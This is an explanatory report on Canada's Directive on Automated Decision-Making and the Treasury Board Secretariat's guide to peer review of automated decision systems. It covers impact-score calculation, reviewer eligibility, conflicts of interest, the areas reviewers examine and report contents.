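# Canada's Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems

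## The directive, the impact score and the duty to seek peer review

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* advises federal departments on arranging peer reviews of software that makes decisions about people or helps officials make them. The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that sets management rules for the federal government, and the Secretariat supports it. One of those rules, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, requires peer review of certain systems. Before such a system affects real cases, the department must have qualified experts examine it and must publish the result.

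A department scores its own automated decision system by filling in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA). The answers place the system at an impact level from 1 (little or no impact) to 4 (very high impact), and systems at every level except 1 need peer review.

### What the directive covers

The directive governs administrative decisions, meaning official decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Ruling on a permit or benefit application is one, and so is appointing someone to a public service job. An automated decision system is any technology that assists or replaces the judgment of the person who would otherwise decide, and it need not involve AI. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in its version of 24 June 2025, gives five conditions, all of which must hold:

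- A federal department uses the system.
- The department developed or bought it after 1 April 2020, or has significantly modified it since.
- The system makes or supports an administrative decision, at any point in the process.
- It replaces or assists human judgment.
- It is in production, which means that it is in use and affects real clients.

The fourth condition is the hardest to apply. For example, a system that triages applications by complexity, using criteria the machine has defined, is in scope because deciding what makes a case complex requires judgment. A system that triages them by age and province of residence, under rules set in legislation, is out of scope because a clerk applying those rules would have no discretion for the machine to take over.

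The directive applies even when a human makes the final decision. It covers, for example, a tool that only summarizes a client's file for the officer who rules on eligibility. It also covers pilots once their outputs feed into decisions about even a few real clients, but not trials on sample data.

The Secretariat counts about 97 federal institutions as bound by the directive. The Canada Revenue Agency's founding statute exempts it, which leaves a large gap because the agency makes decisions about so many people. The directive covers the Department of National Defence but not the Canadian Armed Forces. National security systems are also exempt, though the Secretariat asks departments to follow as many of the requirements as they safely can. A department that cannot meet a requirement may ask a government-wide architecture review board for an exception, once its own senior officials have approved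 the request.

### A directive that binds and a guide that advises

The directive is an administrative policy under the Financial Administration Act, so it has less standing than a statute and more than advice. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, quote the government's definition of a directive as "formal instruction that obliges departments to take (or avoid) specific action". (The three were Secretariat staff writing for a consultation, and their report does not state an official government view.)

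The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* assigns its duties to the Assistant Deputy Minister responsible for the program that uses the system, or to someone else whom the head of the department names. Under it, the Treasury Board may respond to non-compliance with any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows. According to Bitar and colleagues, the possible responses range from training and persuasion to financial penalties for individuals and limits on an institution's authority. They also reported that the Secretariat had never taken disciplinary action over this directive, but their report predates the 2023 amendment and does not cover any action since.

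The guide carries no sanctions of its own, and its wording is mostly "should", "encouraged" and "recommended". A department could organize its review quite differently and still comply with the directive if it consulted the required experts and published the outcome in time. Some of the advice that would make a review demanding, such as picking reviewers from outside the department, is therefore optional, because it appears in the guide but not in the 2023 text of the directive.

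### How the score works

The scoring rules come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a web page dated 28 May 2026. The first part of the two-part questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, which produce a raw impact score of up to 169 points. Questions about the data account for up to 55 of those points, questions about the impact on people for up to 52, and questions about the algorithm itself for up to 15.

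In the second part, 41 questions about mitigation are worth up to 77 points. Ten points are for consulting people about the project, and the other 67 are for measures such as data quality checks, audit trails, a recourse process and privacy safeguards. A department has 15% deducted from its raw risk score if it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, and otherwise gets no deduction. The result, which the Secretariat calls the current score, is converted to a percentage, which falls into one of four bands.

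| Impact level | Percentage band | Approximate points out of 169 | Peer review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, little to no impact | 0–25% | 0–43 | Not required |
| 2, moderate | 26–50% | 44–85 | Required |
| 3, high | 51–75% | 86–127 | Required |
| 4, very high | 76–100% | 128–169 | Required |

The points column assumes that percentages are rounded to the nearest whole number, since the Secretariat does not explain how it treats a score such as 25.4%. It also assumes that the percentage is a share of 169, the maximum raw score given on the page. That is the natural reading, but the page does not state it explicitly.

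The tool's public code supports part of this reading. The README that the Government of Canada published with a prototype shows that each answer's label includes its weight. In the sample question, a "Yes" adds three points and a "No" adds none. The README does not give the maximum score used as the denominator. A real assessment on the federal Open Government Portal, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, is consistent with the reading but does not prove it. In that assessment, a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29 led to a current score of 30, level 1 and no peer review. Thirty points would fall in the lowest band under any maximum of 120 or more. The score cannot itself be the percentage, because 30% would have put the system at level 2.

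The questionnaire has grown since an earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions. Scores from different years are therefore not directly comparable.

### A system near the boundary

Suppose a department builds a tool to sort benefit applications by complexity, and its answers to the risk questions total 48 out of 169 points. That is 28.4%, which puts the tool at level 2, so the department must arrange a peer review. If the department also claims at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points, it passes the 80% mark and earns a deduction that lowers the score from 48 to 40.8, or 24.1%. The tool is then at level 1 and needs no peer review, even though the department's answers about risk are the same.

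There is a reasonable case for the deduction, because honestly earning 62 points takes a good deal of work, and a department that has done it may well be running a safer system. But nobody outside the department has to confirm that it did the work. Checking the AIA is the first task the guide gives a peer reviewer, but a system at level 1 has no peer reviewer. A department's own answers can therefore remove the outside check on them. A department can also reach the threshold without consulting anyone, since the 67 points for other measures are enough.

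On the assumptions above, the deduction can move a system from level 2 to level 1 only if its raw score is from 44 to about 50. A system with 60 risk points stays at level 2 however much mitigation the department reports. The deduction can also move a system from level 4 to level 3, where the directive requires fewer reviewers.

The drop is more likely than it first appears because of when departments complete the AIA. The Secretariat asks them to do so at the start of the design phase and again just before production, and the second version is the one that counts. It also says that mitigation measures do not in themselves change a project's level and that only a new AIA can, but the second AIA is a new one. A project could therefore begin at level 2, with a review in its plans, and finish at level 1.

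When a department does not know the answer to a question, it is to select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for the risk questions it means that unknown risks count as low. In the example, unknown answers that would otherwise have added six points lower the score from 48 to 42 (24.9%), and the tool reaches level 1 without any mitigation. The second AIA should correct this if the department has learned the answers by then.

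An older version of the online questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, also shows users their current score and impact level as they answer, keeps the answers on their own computer, and lets them use it as many times as they need. These features are sensible in a planning tool, but they also let a project team find out how many points separate its project from level 1 and which answers would bring it down to that level.

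None of this is evidence that any department has skewed its answers to avoid a review, and some checks still apply at level 1. The department must publish its final AIA and should be ready to produce supporting documents on request, and the Secretariat oversees compliance. It is harder to say how much that oversight catches. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) groups the AIA with other government tools that rely on self-assessment to produce a number. Benoit Deshaies, one of the officials in charge of the AIA, acknowledged to Kaye that the published assessments vary in quality. Deshaies thought they tend to be more robust when departments work with the Secretariat's team, but departments don't have to do so.

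### Where the guide came from

The directive required peer review when it took effect on 1 April 2019, but there was no established way to carry it out. The government engaged two University of Ottawa professors to design a process. Kelly Bronson studies the social side of new technologies, and Jason Millar works on the ethics of engineering. Their report, *Peer Review for Automated Decision-Making Tools*, appeared in 2020.

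The University of Ottawa's *Shaping responsible AI in government* describes how the researchers developed the guide. They looked for similar reviews elsewhere and, by Millar's account, found that no other government was doing them. So they drew on privacy and environmental impact assessments and research ethics boards instead. From these they derived eleven principles, including independence and proportionality, and built a model process around them. They then tested the process with public servants, including a team from the Secretariat and the Canada School of Public Service that was reviewing an AI tool at the time. They also worked with departments that had their own AI projects, such as the border agency and the employment department.

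The workshops revealed problems that went beyond peer review. When an outside company supplies a system, the time its staff spend producing documents for the reviewers can be expensive. Bronson and Millar advised departments to plan for this cost when they buy the system. They also found that departments were assigning responsibility ad hoc. Their report names an owner for every step, and they wanted records that would remain useful despite frequent job changes in government. They also recommended a team of AI ethics experts to work across government.

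The Secretariat describes Kelly Bronson and Jason Millar's report as a key source for the guide, and the researchers' own centre at the University of Ottawa reports in a notice that the guide adopts many of their recommendations. The centre has an interest in making that claim, but the text of the guide supports a fair part of it. The guide lists separate duties for the department and the reviewer, and it makes the department responsible for securing documents from outside suppliers. It does not provide for the cross-government team of ethics experts.

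The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat published the final guide on 6 January 2025, almost five years after the report. Bronson, Millar and colleagues had reviewed a draft in May 2024. An undated draft, the Secretariat's *Guide on peer review (Draft)*, lists key questions under each area that reviewers should examine. The final version omits these questions and refers reviewers to a separate checklist.

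### The 2025 amendment

The Secretariat was already reviewing the directive when the guide came out, and the update followed a few months later. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a wiki page for public servants, consultation was to close on 8 January 2025 and the new text was due in late spring. IAB Canada's *Policy Summer Reading List*, a notice from an advertising trade body, reported at the start of that summer that the update had come out that week.

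The date was most likely 24 June 2025. The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, from a consultancy, gives 24 June 2026 as the compliance deadline for systems that departments had developed or procured before 24 June 2025. *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on fitting an American risk framework to Canadian rules, gives the same deadline for existing systems. That deadline has now passed, and it is unclear whether newer systems received a grace period, since neither source mentions one. Under the previous amendment, the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect on 25 April 2023, new systems had six months to adjust and existing systems had a year.

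The 2025 amendment also moved the peer review clause. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) originally listed the requirement as subsection 6.3.5, and the current web version lists it as 6.3.7. The clauses on Gender-based Analysis Plus (the federal method for assessing how a measure affects different groups) and on legal advice moved down by two as well, while the monitoring clause kept its number. Presumably the Treasury Board inserted two new clauses between monitoring and peer review. Subsection 6.3.7 of the 2023 text is about employee training, so the old numbering can mislead.

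## Who may act as a reviewer

A system at impact level 2 or 3 needs at least one expert reviewer, and a system at level 4 needs at least two. The guide repeats these minimums from Appendix C, the directive's table of requirements for each impact level. Levels 2 and 3 have the same minimum even though the directive's 2023 text describes level 3 impacts as ongoing and hard to reverse. On the scoring assumptions above, systems with 44 and 127 risk points each need at least one reviewer, and a system with 128 needs at least two.

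### The eligible groups

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guide gives one list of eligible experts for all three levels. The 2023 text of the Secretariat's directive has two lists, and the one for level 4 is narrower.

| | Guide, levels 2 to 4 | Directive (2023), levels 2 and 3 | Directive (2023), level 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government | Federal, provincial or municipal experts | The same, plus territorial experts | Experts from three named federal bodies |
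| Universities and colleges | Faculty members | Faculty members | Faculty members |
| Civil society | Researchers from non-governmental organizations, advocacy groups, unions or professional associations | Researchers from a relevant non-governmental organization | As at levels 2 and 3 |
| Outside suppliers | Vendors, or individuals from other external organizations | A contracted vendor with a relevant specialization | As at levels 2 and 3 |
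| Advisory board | A data and automation board specified by the Secretariat | The same | The same |
| Journal article instead of experts | Not mentioned | Allowed | Allowed |

The three federal bodies are the National Research Council, Statistics Canada and the Communications Security Establishment, which handles signals intelligence and cyber security. The Secretariat does not explain the choice, but all three have strong technical staff and are mostly separate from the programs that decide on benefits and permits. Provincial, territorial and municipal officials do not count at level 4. A department working only from the guide could recruit a data scientist from a provincial health ministry for a level 4 review, then find that this person did not count toward the required two reviewers. The guide links its list to Appendix C, so a careful department would catch the mistake.

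The restriction applies only to government experts. Appendix C calls for "at least two of the following experts", which could mean two people or two kinds of expert. The guide takes it to mean two people. On that reading, two consultants from private firms would be enough for a system with very high impact.

The advisory board is the only option that gives the Secretariat a say in who does the review. A department that wants to use it writes to the Secretariat with its completed AIA, information about the system, its timelines and the security classifications involved. The guide does not name a board or any members.

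### The journal route and the current text

Under the 2023 text, a department could publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. If the article was behind a paywall, the department also had to make a plain language summary openly available. This option existed at all three levels, so a journal article could replace even the two experts at level 4.

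In November 2024, the Secretariat proposed ending the option of review by a journal. Its consultation slides, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), explain that a journal's review was unlikely to match the "breadth of technical and ethical assessment" that the directive expects. This seems right. A journal's referees decide whether a manuscript deserves publication, and they could read the specifications closely without ever seeing the AIA, the privacy assessment or the arrangements for clients who want to challenge a decision. The Secretariat does not discuss one advantage of journal review, which is that an editor picks the referees, whereas a department that consults experts normally picks them itself.

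It is not certain that the Treasury Board adopted the change. The guide, updated after the 2025 amendment, does not mention journals, which is consistent with their removal. But it also omits the special list of federal bodies at level 4, which the Secretariat had proposed to keep, so an omission from the guide is weak evidence about Appendix C. The proposed wording may also differ from the adopted text. Peer review is clause 6.3.6 in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), but the updated guide cites 6.3.7, so the Treasury Board must have changed something after the consultation draft. The journal route has probably been removed, but a department should check the current Appendix C before relying on that or on any of the 2023 wording in the table.

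The same draft would have added a fourth federal body at level 4, Shared Services Canada, which runs networks and data centres for much of the government. It is just as uncertain whether this change was adopted. The addition would widen a small pool of reviewers, but the agency's experts could have a conflict of interest if it also hosts the system under review.

### What "qualified" means

The directive calls for qualified experts, but neither the 2023 definitions nor the proposed ones cover the term. The guide fills the gap. It asks for enough depth and breadth of expertise, gained over at least five years of work, and gives four examples of relevant experience:

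- research on how projects or policies affect society, for example using a human rights framework or Gender-based Analysis Plus
- analysis of datasets, including building models and testing them for bias
- design, development or implementation of automated decision systems
- evaluation of systems over their life cycle, with attention to the people and organizations around the software as well as the software itself.

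A department may accept a mix of education and experience in place of the five years, and the guide sets no minimum for the mix. A recent doctoral graduate could therefore qualify if the department agreed. The guide uses the word "must" for the five-year rule, but the rule appears only in the guide, which is advisory.

No outside body certifies reviewers. They confirm their own expertise, and the department decides whether to accept it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's French template for the agreement between department and reviewer, *Modèle d'un énoncé des travaux* (statement of work template), ends with the reviewer's attestation that they have the expertise, capacity and time for the job.

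Reviewers also need the appropriate security clearance, or must be able to get it before they start. The template lists three levels, from enhanced reliability to top secret. Its clearance section is optional, so presumably a reviewer who will see nothing sensitive doesn't need one. An official at Statistics Canada probably has clearance already, while a professor or a researcher at a small advocacy group may have to wait for it. The guide lists clearance among the factors that affect how long a review takes, so a project team in a hurry has a reason to choose a reviewer from inside government.

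### Whether one person can cover both fields

The guide divides the necessary expertise into technical fields, such as machine learning, statistics and systems engineering, and ethical fields, such as privacy, public policy, and diversity and inclusion. An earlier draft, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on peer review* (2024), introduced the fields with "including". The final wording is "including both of the following", so the Secretariat evidently wants every review to cover both groups. For this reason, it strongly recommends several experts at every level, but at levels 2 and 3 a department can comply without following this recommendation.

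As written, the standard is fairly easy for one person to meet, because public policy counts as an ethical field and the guide does not ask for five years in each field. Someone who has spent five years building statistical models in a policy branch could plausibly claim experience in both statistics and public policy.

Doing the work is harder, because the guide's examination covers eleven areas, from the model and its data to security, privacy and staff training. A statistician may be good at finding that a model makes more errors for one group of applicants, but have little idea whether a refusal letter gives an applicant enough to challenge the decision. A privacy lawyer is likely to have the opposite gap. Probably few people can do both well, and a department has to find one who is available and can be cleared. The guide does not call for a lone reviewer to state in the report which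 areas fell outside their expertise, so readers may not be able to tell a thorough examination from a superficial one. This looks like a real weakness at level 3, where high impacts are expected under the 2023 text and one reviewer is still enough.

### People affected by the system

The Secretariat recommends including people from affected groups "in consultations on peer review" where possible at levels 2 to 4. It also asks departments to consider gender, race, ethnicity and other identity factors when they select reviewers.

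The first recommendation could mean that affected people should be among the reviewers, or that somebody should talk to them while the review is being arranged. The qualification rules make the second reading easier to carry out. Someone who has claimed benefits may know a great deal about how the benefits system fails, but none of the guide's four examples of relevant experience describes that knowledge. An advocacy group could put forward a researcher who has both kinds of experience, and the guide's list of civil society bodies allows for this. The 2023 text of Appendix C does not require any contact with affected groups as part of peer review.

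### Conflicts of interest

Under the guide, reviewers should disclose anything that could compromise their impartiality. The guide gives three examples that could be real, apparent or potential conflicts of interest: involvement in designing or implementing the system, an institutional affiliation or other professional or personal relationship, and payment for the review.

The definition of a conflict of interest is so broad that every paid consultant has something to disclose, as does every public servant who works for the department that owns the system. An unpaid professor with no ties to the department might have nothing to disclose, but a department cannot count on finding one. Departments must therefore rely mainly on the next step, which is to assess and mitigate each conflict before signing an agreement. The agreement should include a conflict of interest declaration. If the department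 and reviewer cannot mitigate the conflict, they should not sign. If they have already signed, the reviewer should withdraw and the department should end the agreement.

The guide does not define adequate mitigation of a conflict of interest. For particular cases, it refers departments to their own values and ethics teams and suggests that reviewers consult the equivalent team where they work. In the template's attestation, reviewers confirm that they have disclosed any relevant conflict but need not confirm that they have none, which leaves the department to judge whether mitigation is adequate.

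Federal public servants must follow the government's Directive on Conflict of Interest and its Values and Ethics Code throughout the review, while outside contractors "should" follow the disclosure requirements in the Code of Conduct for Procurement. The 2023 text of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making has no conflict of interest rule for peer review, so the rule against hiring someone who helped build the system comes from the guide.

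The Secretariat advises departments to choose experts from outside their own organization. If they use public servants, they should avoid anyone who has worked on the project or belongs to a closely related line of business. They should also be wary of reciprocal reviews, in which two departments examine each other's systems, because outsiders could see them as biased. Each department would know that a harsh report might invite one in return. Such arrangements are still tempting because another department with its own AI project has people who know the directive, hold clearances and cost little.

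The Secretariat advises that any fee be fair, clearly documented and, where possible, paid to the reviewer's institution. Paying a university instead of the professor weakens the professor's personal incentive. This helps much less with a consulting firm, because the firm itself wants the next contract. The template's payment clause commits the department on signature to pay for the agreed services, and does not tie the fee to the reviewer's findings. Banning payment would probably make things worse, because it would favour public servants, who already draw a salary, over researchers at small organizations that cannot donate weeks of work.

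### How independent the reviewer is

The department whose system is under review decides what expertise it needs, drafts the statement of work, approaches candidates and chooses among them, judges their conflicts of interest, and may pay the reviewers. Unlike financial auditors, whom companies also choose and pay, reviewers of automated decision systems have no professional body that licenses them and can discipline them.

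At level 2, the least a project team could do to satisfy the 2023 text is ask a qualified colleague from another branch of its own department to review the system, and then publish a summary of the colleague's findings. Appendix C accepts experts from any federal institution and does not exclude the one that owns the system.

One reason to let departments choose reviewers is that they know what their systems do and which specialists could examine them. Another is that the Assistant Deputy Minister is accountable for the result in any case. A central body that appointed reviewers would also need staff and could delay reviews. The cross-government team of ethics experts that Bronson and Millar recommended might have supplied some reviewers whom no single department had picked.

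The safeguards offer some protection, though they vary in strength. Disclosure depends on the reviewer's candour and the department's judgment, and the department usually wants the project to go ahead. The documented agreement is somewhat stronger because it fixes the scope and deliverables in advance, commits the reviewer to assess the system critically, and has the department point out likely weaknesses, such as incomplete or biased training data. A reviewer who later meets resistance can cite the agreement both sides signed.

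Naming reviewers is probably the most useful safeguard, because it does not depend on the department's opinion of its own reviewer. The guide asks for each reviewer's name and affiliation in the final report. This puts reviewers' reputations behind their findings and lets journalists or advocacy groups look up their ties to the department. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Peer Review Report Template* also asks for a statement that the reviewer has no real or perceived interest, or a description of the interest and how it has been mitigated. However, the template is optional, and the guide's own list of report contents omits this statement. A report that follows only the list could name a reviewer's consulting firm without mentioning that the firm has other contracts with the department. If the department publishes a summary instead of the full report, the guide does not ask it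 to include the reviewer's name.

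## What the reviewers examine, and when

Reviewers need time to read the file and question the people who built the system. In its guide, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat gives one to three months as an example and advises departments to allow for this time in the project plan.

### When the review takes place

Under the guide, the peer review should come after any privacy assessment. By then the department should also have finished, or at least started, the AIA and the security assessment.

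The guide does not specify which of the department's two AIAs the reviewer checks. The one from the start of design contains predictions about a system nobody has built yet, so checking it alone would reveal little. It would make sense for the department to draft the pre-production AIA before the review and finalize it after hearing from the reviewer.

The Secretariat wants the review to start early enough for the department to fix any problems, but late enough for the reviewer to assess the actual system. Doing both is hard. Suppose a reviewer finds that the training data for a benefits tool includes hardly any applications from northern communities. Six months before launch, the team can collect more data and retrain the model, but three weeks before, it must either delay or launch with a known fault. However, a reviewer who starts six months early may be assessing a prototype whose model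 the team may later replace.

The Secretariat does not ask reviewers to examine the system again after the department has changed it, though they should be available for follow-up discussions. A department with enough time could show the reviewer the design early and leave the formal examination until the system is nearly finished.

Teams that release software in small steps should aim to finish the review before the first release goes into production. Later releases may differ greatly from the one the reviewer saw. In its scope guide, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat treats a system as new if changes to its scope or functions could affect decisions, and calls for a new AIA. The guide's examples of documents that may need updating include the privacy and security assessments, but not the peer review. A new system at level 2 or higher would logically need a new review, though the Secretariat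 could make this clearer.

Pilots with real clients also have to wait for the review, so reviewers of a new system have no results from actual use. The best substitute may be a trial in which the department runs the tool on current applications but doesn't show the outputs to the officers deciding those applications. The directive doesn't cover such a trial, so the department can run it before the review.

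### What the department hands over

The reviewer starts with the department's own account of the system. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Peer review statement of work template*, the department describes the clients affected, the decision involved, how far the system automates it, and the safeguards and recourse options. The guide then suggests five groups of documents:

- **Roles and staff:** who designs, runs and monitors the system, under what authority, and how employees learn to use it.
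- **The system:** its functions and limits, the points at which humans intervene, its source code and audit trails, and details of the model, including its performance and the alternatives considered.
- **Data and privacy:** where the data came from, any sharing agreements, unresolved quality problems and the privacy impact assessment.
- **Fairness and effects on clients:** bias tests, the GBA Plus, recourse options, notices, explanations and feedback from consultations.
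- **Risk and security:** mitigation strategies, the authorization to operate, procurement details for a supplier's system and, at levels 3 and 4, continuity plans.

For software from outside government, the file should also include a supply chain risk report from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security.

The Secretariat notes that a well-completed AIA often contains much of this information. Relying on the AIA saves reviewers work, but it also makes their review a weaker check on the AIA itself. If the AIA mentions a bias test and the file contains no test report, the reviewer has only the department's word that the test took place. Test logs, contracts and other documents the team produced for its own use are more helpful.

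### Limits on access

Reviewers may never get to use the model, because the guide recommends access only "where possible". They can assess the documents "without necessarily replicating the outputs". Some flexibility is reasonable because reproducing a department's results could take weeks and require sensitive data. But a reviewer who has only read a test report may be unable to tell whether the team left out difficult cases.

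Access is probably harder to arrange when a supplier owns the model. Under the 2023 directive from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the government must retain the right to access and test proprietary systems when a specific audit, investigation, examination or similar proceeding requires it. It must also be able to authorize outsiders to review them. A peer review might count as an examination, but the directive does not specify this, so a department would be safer writing reviewer access into the contract.

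The department may also remove identifying details from the data before sharing it. The department and the reviewer should then decide together whether the altered data is good enough for the review. If the department has deleted postal codes and grouped ages into broad bands, for example, the reviewer may be unable to test how the tool treats older rural applicants.

### Checking the AIA

The reviewer's first task is to compare the AIA answers with the other evidence and confirm the impact level. The 2023 peer review clause covers only the system. In November 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed adding the AIA and supporting documents to it. If the Treasury Board did not adopt that change, the advice to check the AIA comes only from the guide.

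An archived edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Complete the review checklist*, which appears to predate the final guide, has three questions for this step. Reviewers consider whether the department answered every question accurately, whether the documents support the answers, and whether any discrepancies point to a different impact level. If they do, reviewers also consider whether the peer review requirement changes.

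If the AIA needs updating, the reviewer should pause until the reviewer and the department have resolved the discrepancies. Otherwise the reviewer could spend weeks checking the system against the requirements for the wrong level. However, a reviewer cannot make a department change its answers, and the guide does not name anyone to settle a disagreement.

Unknown answers are a good place to look for missing points, because departments give them the lowest score. The questionnaire's opening section may also help, since a text version from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has fields there for the respondent's name and job title, and for the teams consulted. If the privacy team is not listed, the reviewer has a reason to check the privacy answers closely.

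### An error that changes the level

Suppose a benefits tool scores 84 out of 169 risk points, or 49.7%, and has too few mitigation points to earn the 15% deduction. This puts it at level 2. The reviewer then reads a data-sharing agreement and finds that the tool uses personal information missing from the AIA. Correcting the answers adds four points, which raises the score to 88, or 52.1%, and moves the tool to level 3.

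The consequences depend on Appendix C. The table shows the 2023 requirements and the changes proposed in November 2024. The text adopted in 2025 may differ from those proposals.

| Requirement | Level 2 (2023) | Level 3 (2023) | November 2024 proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human involvement | The system may decide without direct human involvement | A human must make the final decision, with specific intervention points before it | Keeps this difference and adds human review of the system's recommendations at level 3 |
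| Approval | None | Deputy head, the department's top official | Assistant Deputy Minister at level 2, deputy head at level 3 |
| Training | Documentation on the system | Documentation and completed courses | Role-based training at both levels, technical and recurring at level 3 |
| Notice to clients | Plain language notice | Notice and published documentation about the system | Notice at both levels, with a pointer to a published explanation at level 3 |
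| Continuity planning | None | Recovery strategies and continuity plans | No separate requirement |
| Minimum number of reviewers | One | One | One |

The rule on human involvement could be the most disruptive. If the department built the tool to approve or refuse applications automatically, it would have to redesign the process and find officers to make the final decisions.

The continuity requirement probably survived, even though the proposals omitted it. In the 2023 directive, the clause on legal advice comes five places after the peer review clause. The proposals reduced that gap to four, but it is five again in the current numbering. The current guide still lists continuity plans for levels 3 and 4.

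Reviewers should check the mitigation answers just as carefully, because a small error there can also change the level. For example, a system with 95 risk points and 62 mitigation points gets a 15% deduction, which lowers its score to 80.75 (47.8%) and puts it at level 2. If the reviewer finds that a safeguard worth one point does not exist, the system loses the whole deduction and moves to level 3, at 56.2%. Departments do use the deduction. In a level 2 assessment from Public Services and Procurement Canada, a raw score of 54 became a current score of 46, which matches a 15% reduction.

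### The other areas of examination

The archived checklist has 49 main questions under ten headings, including the three about the AIA. For each question, the reviewer chooses an answer from a menu and can add comments. The Secretariat sets no pass marks, so reviewers must judge how much evidence is enough. For a tool that sorts benefit applications, the evidence might look like this:

| Area | Evidence that would probably satisfy a reviewer | Evidence that probably would not |
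| --- | --- | --- |
| Compliance with the directive | Draft client notices, and legal advice from the concept stage | A plan to write the notices after launch |
| Data quality | A record of each dataset's source, owner, changes and known errors | A file of past cases whose origin nobody can explain |
| Fairness | Error rates for each client group, and a sample refusal letter with specific reasons | One overall accuracy figure |
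| Privacy | A privacy impact assessment that covers all the personal information used | An assessment of an older system that used less information |
| Security | A completed security assessment and a signed authority to operate | A supplier's assurance that its product is secure |
| Model development | Reasons for choosing each variable, and results on cases the model had not seen | Use of postal codes with no check on whether they stand in for ethnicity |
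| Risk management | A person responsible for each risk, and a threshold for action | A list that nobody has updated since the design stage |
| Governance | A named official who can suspend the system, and a log of model versions | Two branches that each expect the other to monitor it |
| Operational readiness | Tests at the busiest expected volume, and a plan for outages | A demonstration on a few dozen applications |
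| Change management | Training in which officers practise on cases the tool gets wrong | An email announcing the launch date |

Reviewers can assess only the department's plans for some requirements, such as publishing results on a system's effectiveness, which a department cannot do before using the system. If the department will miss a deadline, the reviewer considers whether it has given the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat a plan for meeting the requirement. The November 2024 proposals would also require departments to send the Secretariat a summary of the system's fairness, effectiveness and compliance before production. The proposals numbered this requirement 6.5.2, and the Secretariat's current AIA page cites a reporting clause with that number, so the requirement probably took effect.

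When a model learns from past decisions, data quality depends on more than complete, well-documented records. Many of the past refusals may have been wrong, and the model will learn to repeat them. The checklist covers methods of labelling data, so a thorough reviewer could ask the department to have officers re-examine a sample of old cases.

Fairness has nine questions, more than any other area. They cover statistical bias, barriers for people with disabilities, and procedural fairness, which includes giving clients reasons for a decision and a way to challenge it. A model with the same low error rate for every group could still fail on fairness if nobody can explain why it recommended a refusal.

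The checklist is looser than the guide on privacy and security. Under the checklist, the privacy impact assessment can still be under way during the review, although the guide places the review after that assessment. The checklist also omits the supply chain risk report, which the guide tells reviewers to confirm. The guide allows a review to begin during the security assessment but says the reviewer should verify that the assessment is complete, so a reviewer who starts early may have to leave this part open until the security staff finish. On privacy, the reviewer confirms that the department has checked its legal authority to collect the information but does not have to repeat the legal analysis.

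Risk management should involve more than listing possible harms. The Secretariat's scope guide advises departments to test their mitigation measures as well as the system's functions. If a department claims credit for an override button in its AIA, the reviewer can ask for evidence that officers have tried it and that it works.

The guide covers change management, but the checklist has no heading for it. The checklist puts questions about staff training and telling clients about the tool under operational readiness, and has no question that matches what the guide calls "cultural integration". Training is especially important at level 3, where a human must make the final decision, because an officer who accepts every recommendation without much thought would add little protection.

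### Checking processes and testing performance

Most of the checklist is about whether the department has taken a particular step or plans to. Only one question, whether the system performs "at an acceptable level to meet client and operational needs", is directly about how well the system works. The checklist does not define an acceptable level or include a question about how often officers make mistakes without the tool, which would be a natural comparison.

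Suppose the department tests its tool on 10,000 past applications, and the tool sorts 5% of them wrongly. The error rate is 4% for the 9,000 applicants who did not need an interpreter and 14% for the 1,000 who did. One checklist question is whether the department has assessed performance across population groups. The correct answer is yes, and a hurried reviewer might stop there. A reviewer who reads the figures will see that the error rate is more than three times as high for people who need an interpreter, and could report this as a major issue. With access to the model, the reviewer could also change only the interpreter field in an application and see whether the result changes.

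Checking that processes exist is still useful. A system can pass every test before launch and get worse later as applicants or program rules change, and the department needs monitoring to notice. But a review based only on documents mainly shows how well the department has prepared. For high-impact systems, reviewers should probably press for access to the model and, if they cannot get it, explain in their report how that limited the review.

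### Disclosing the use of generative AI

The guide asks the department to disclose and describe its use of generative AI in designing and developing the system, which would include using a chatbot to write code or create test cases. It asks the reviewer to do the same for the review itself. The Secretariat does not ban either use, and refers reviewers to its separate guide on generative AI for best practices and documentation requirements.

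If developers and reviewers both disclose how they used AI, they could find a problem that neither would notice alone. For example, if developers use a language model to write test cases and the reviewer uses the same model to judge whether the tests are adequate, the model may miss the same cases both times. Reviewers must also keep the department's information confidential, so they need to be careful about what they enter into an outside AI service.

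The archived checklist has no question about generative AI, and the guide's list of report contents does not mention the disclosures that the department and the reviewer make to each other about using it. A reviewer could describe these disclosures in the report's methodology section. Otherwise, the public might never learn of them.

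## The report, its publication and the record so far

Reviewers set out their findings in a written report. In its guide, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat links to a template but does not insist on it. Whatever the format, the report should include:

- the date of the review, the version of the model, and each reviewer's name and affiliation
- an executive summary, the background and the method
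- a statement that confirms the impact level and the accuracy of the AIA
- major issues, minor issues and recommendations
- a conclusion
- an annex with references and the completed checklist.

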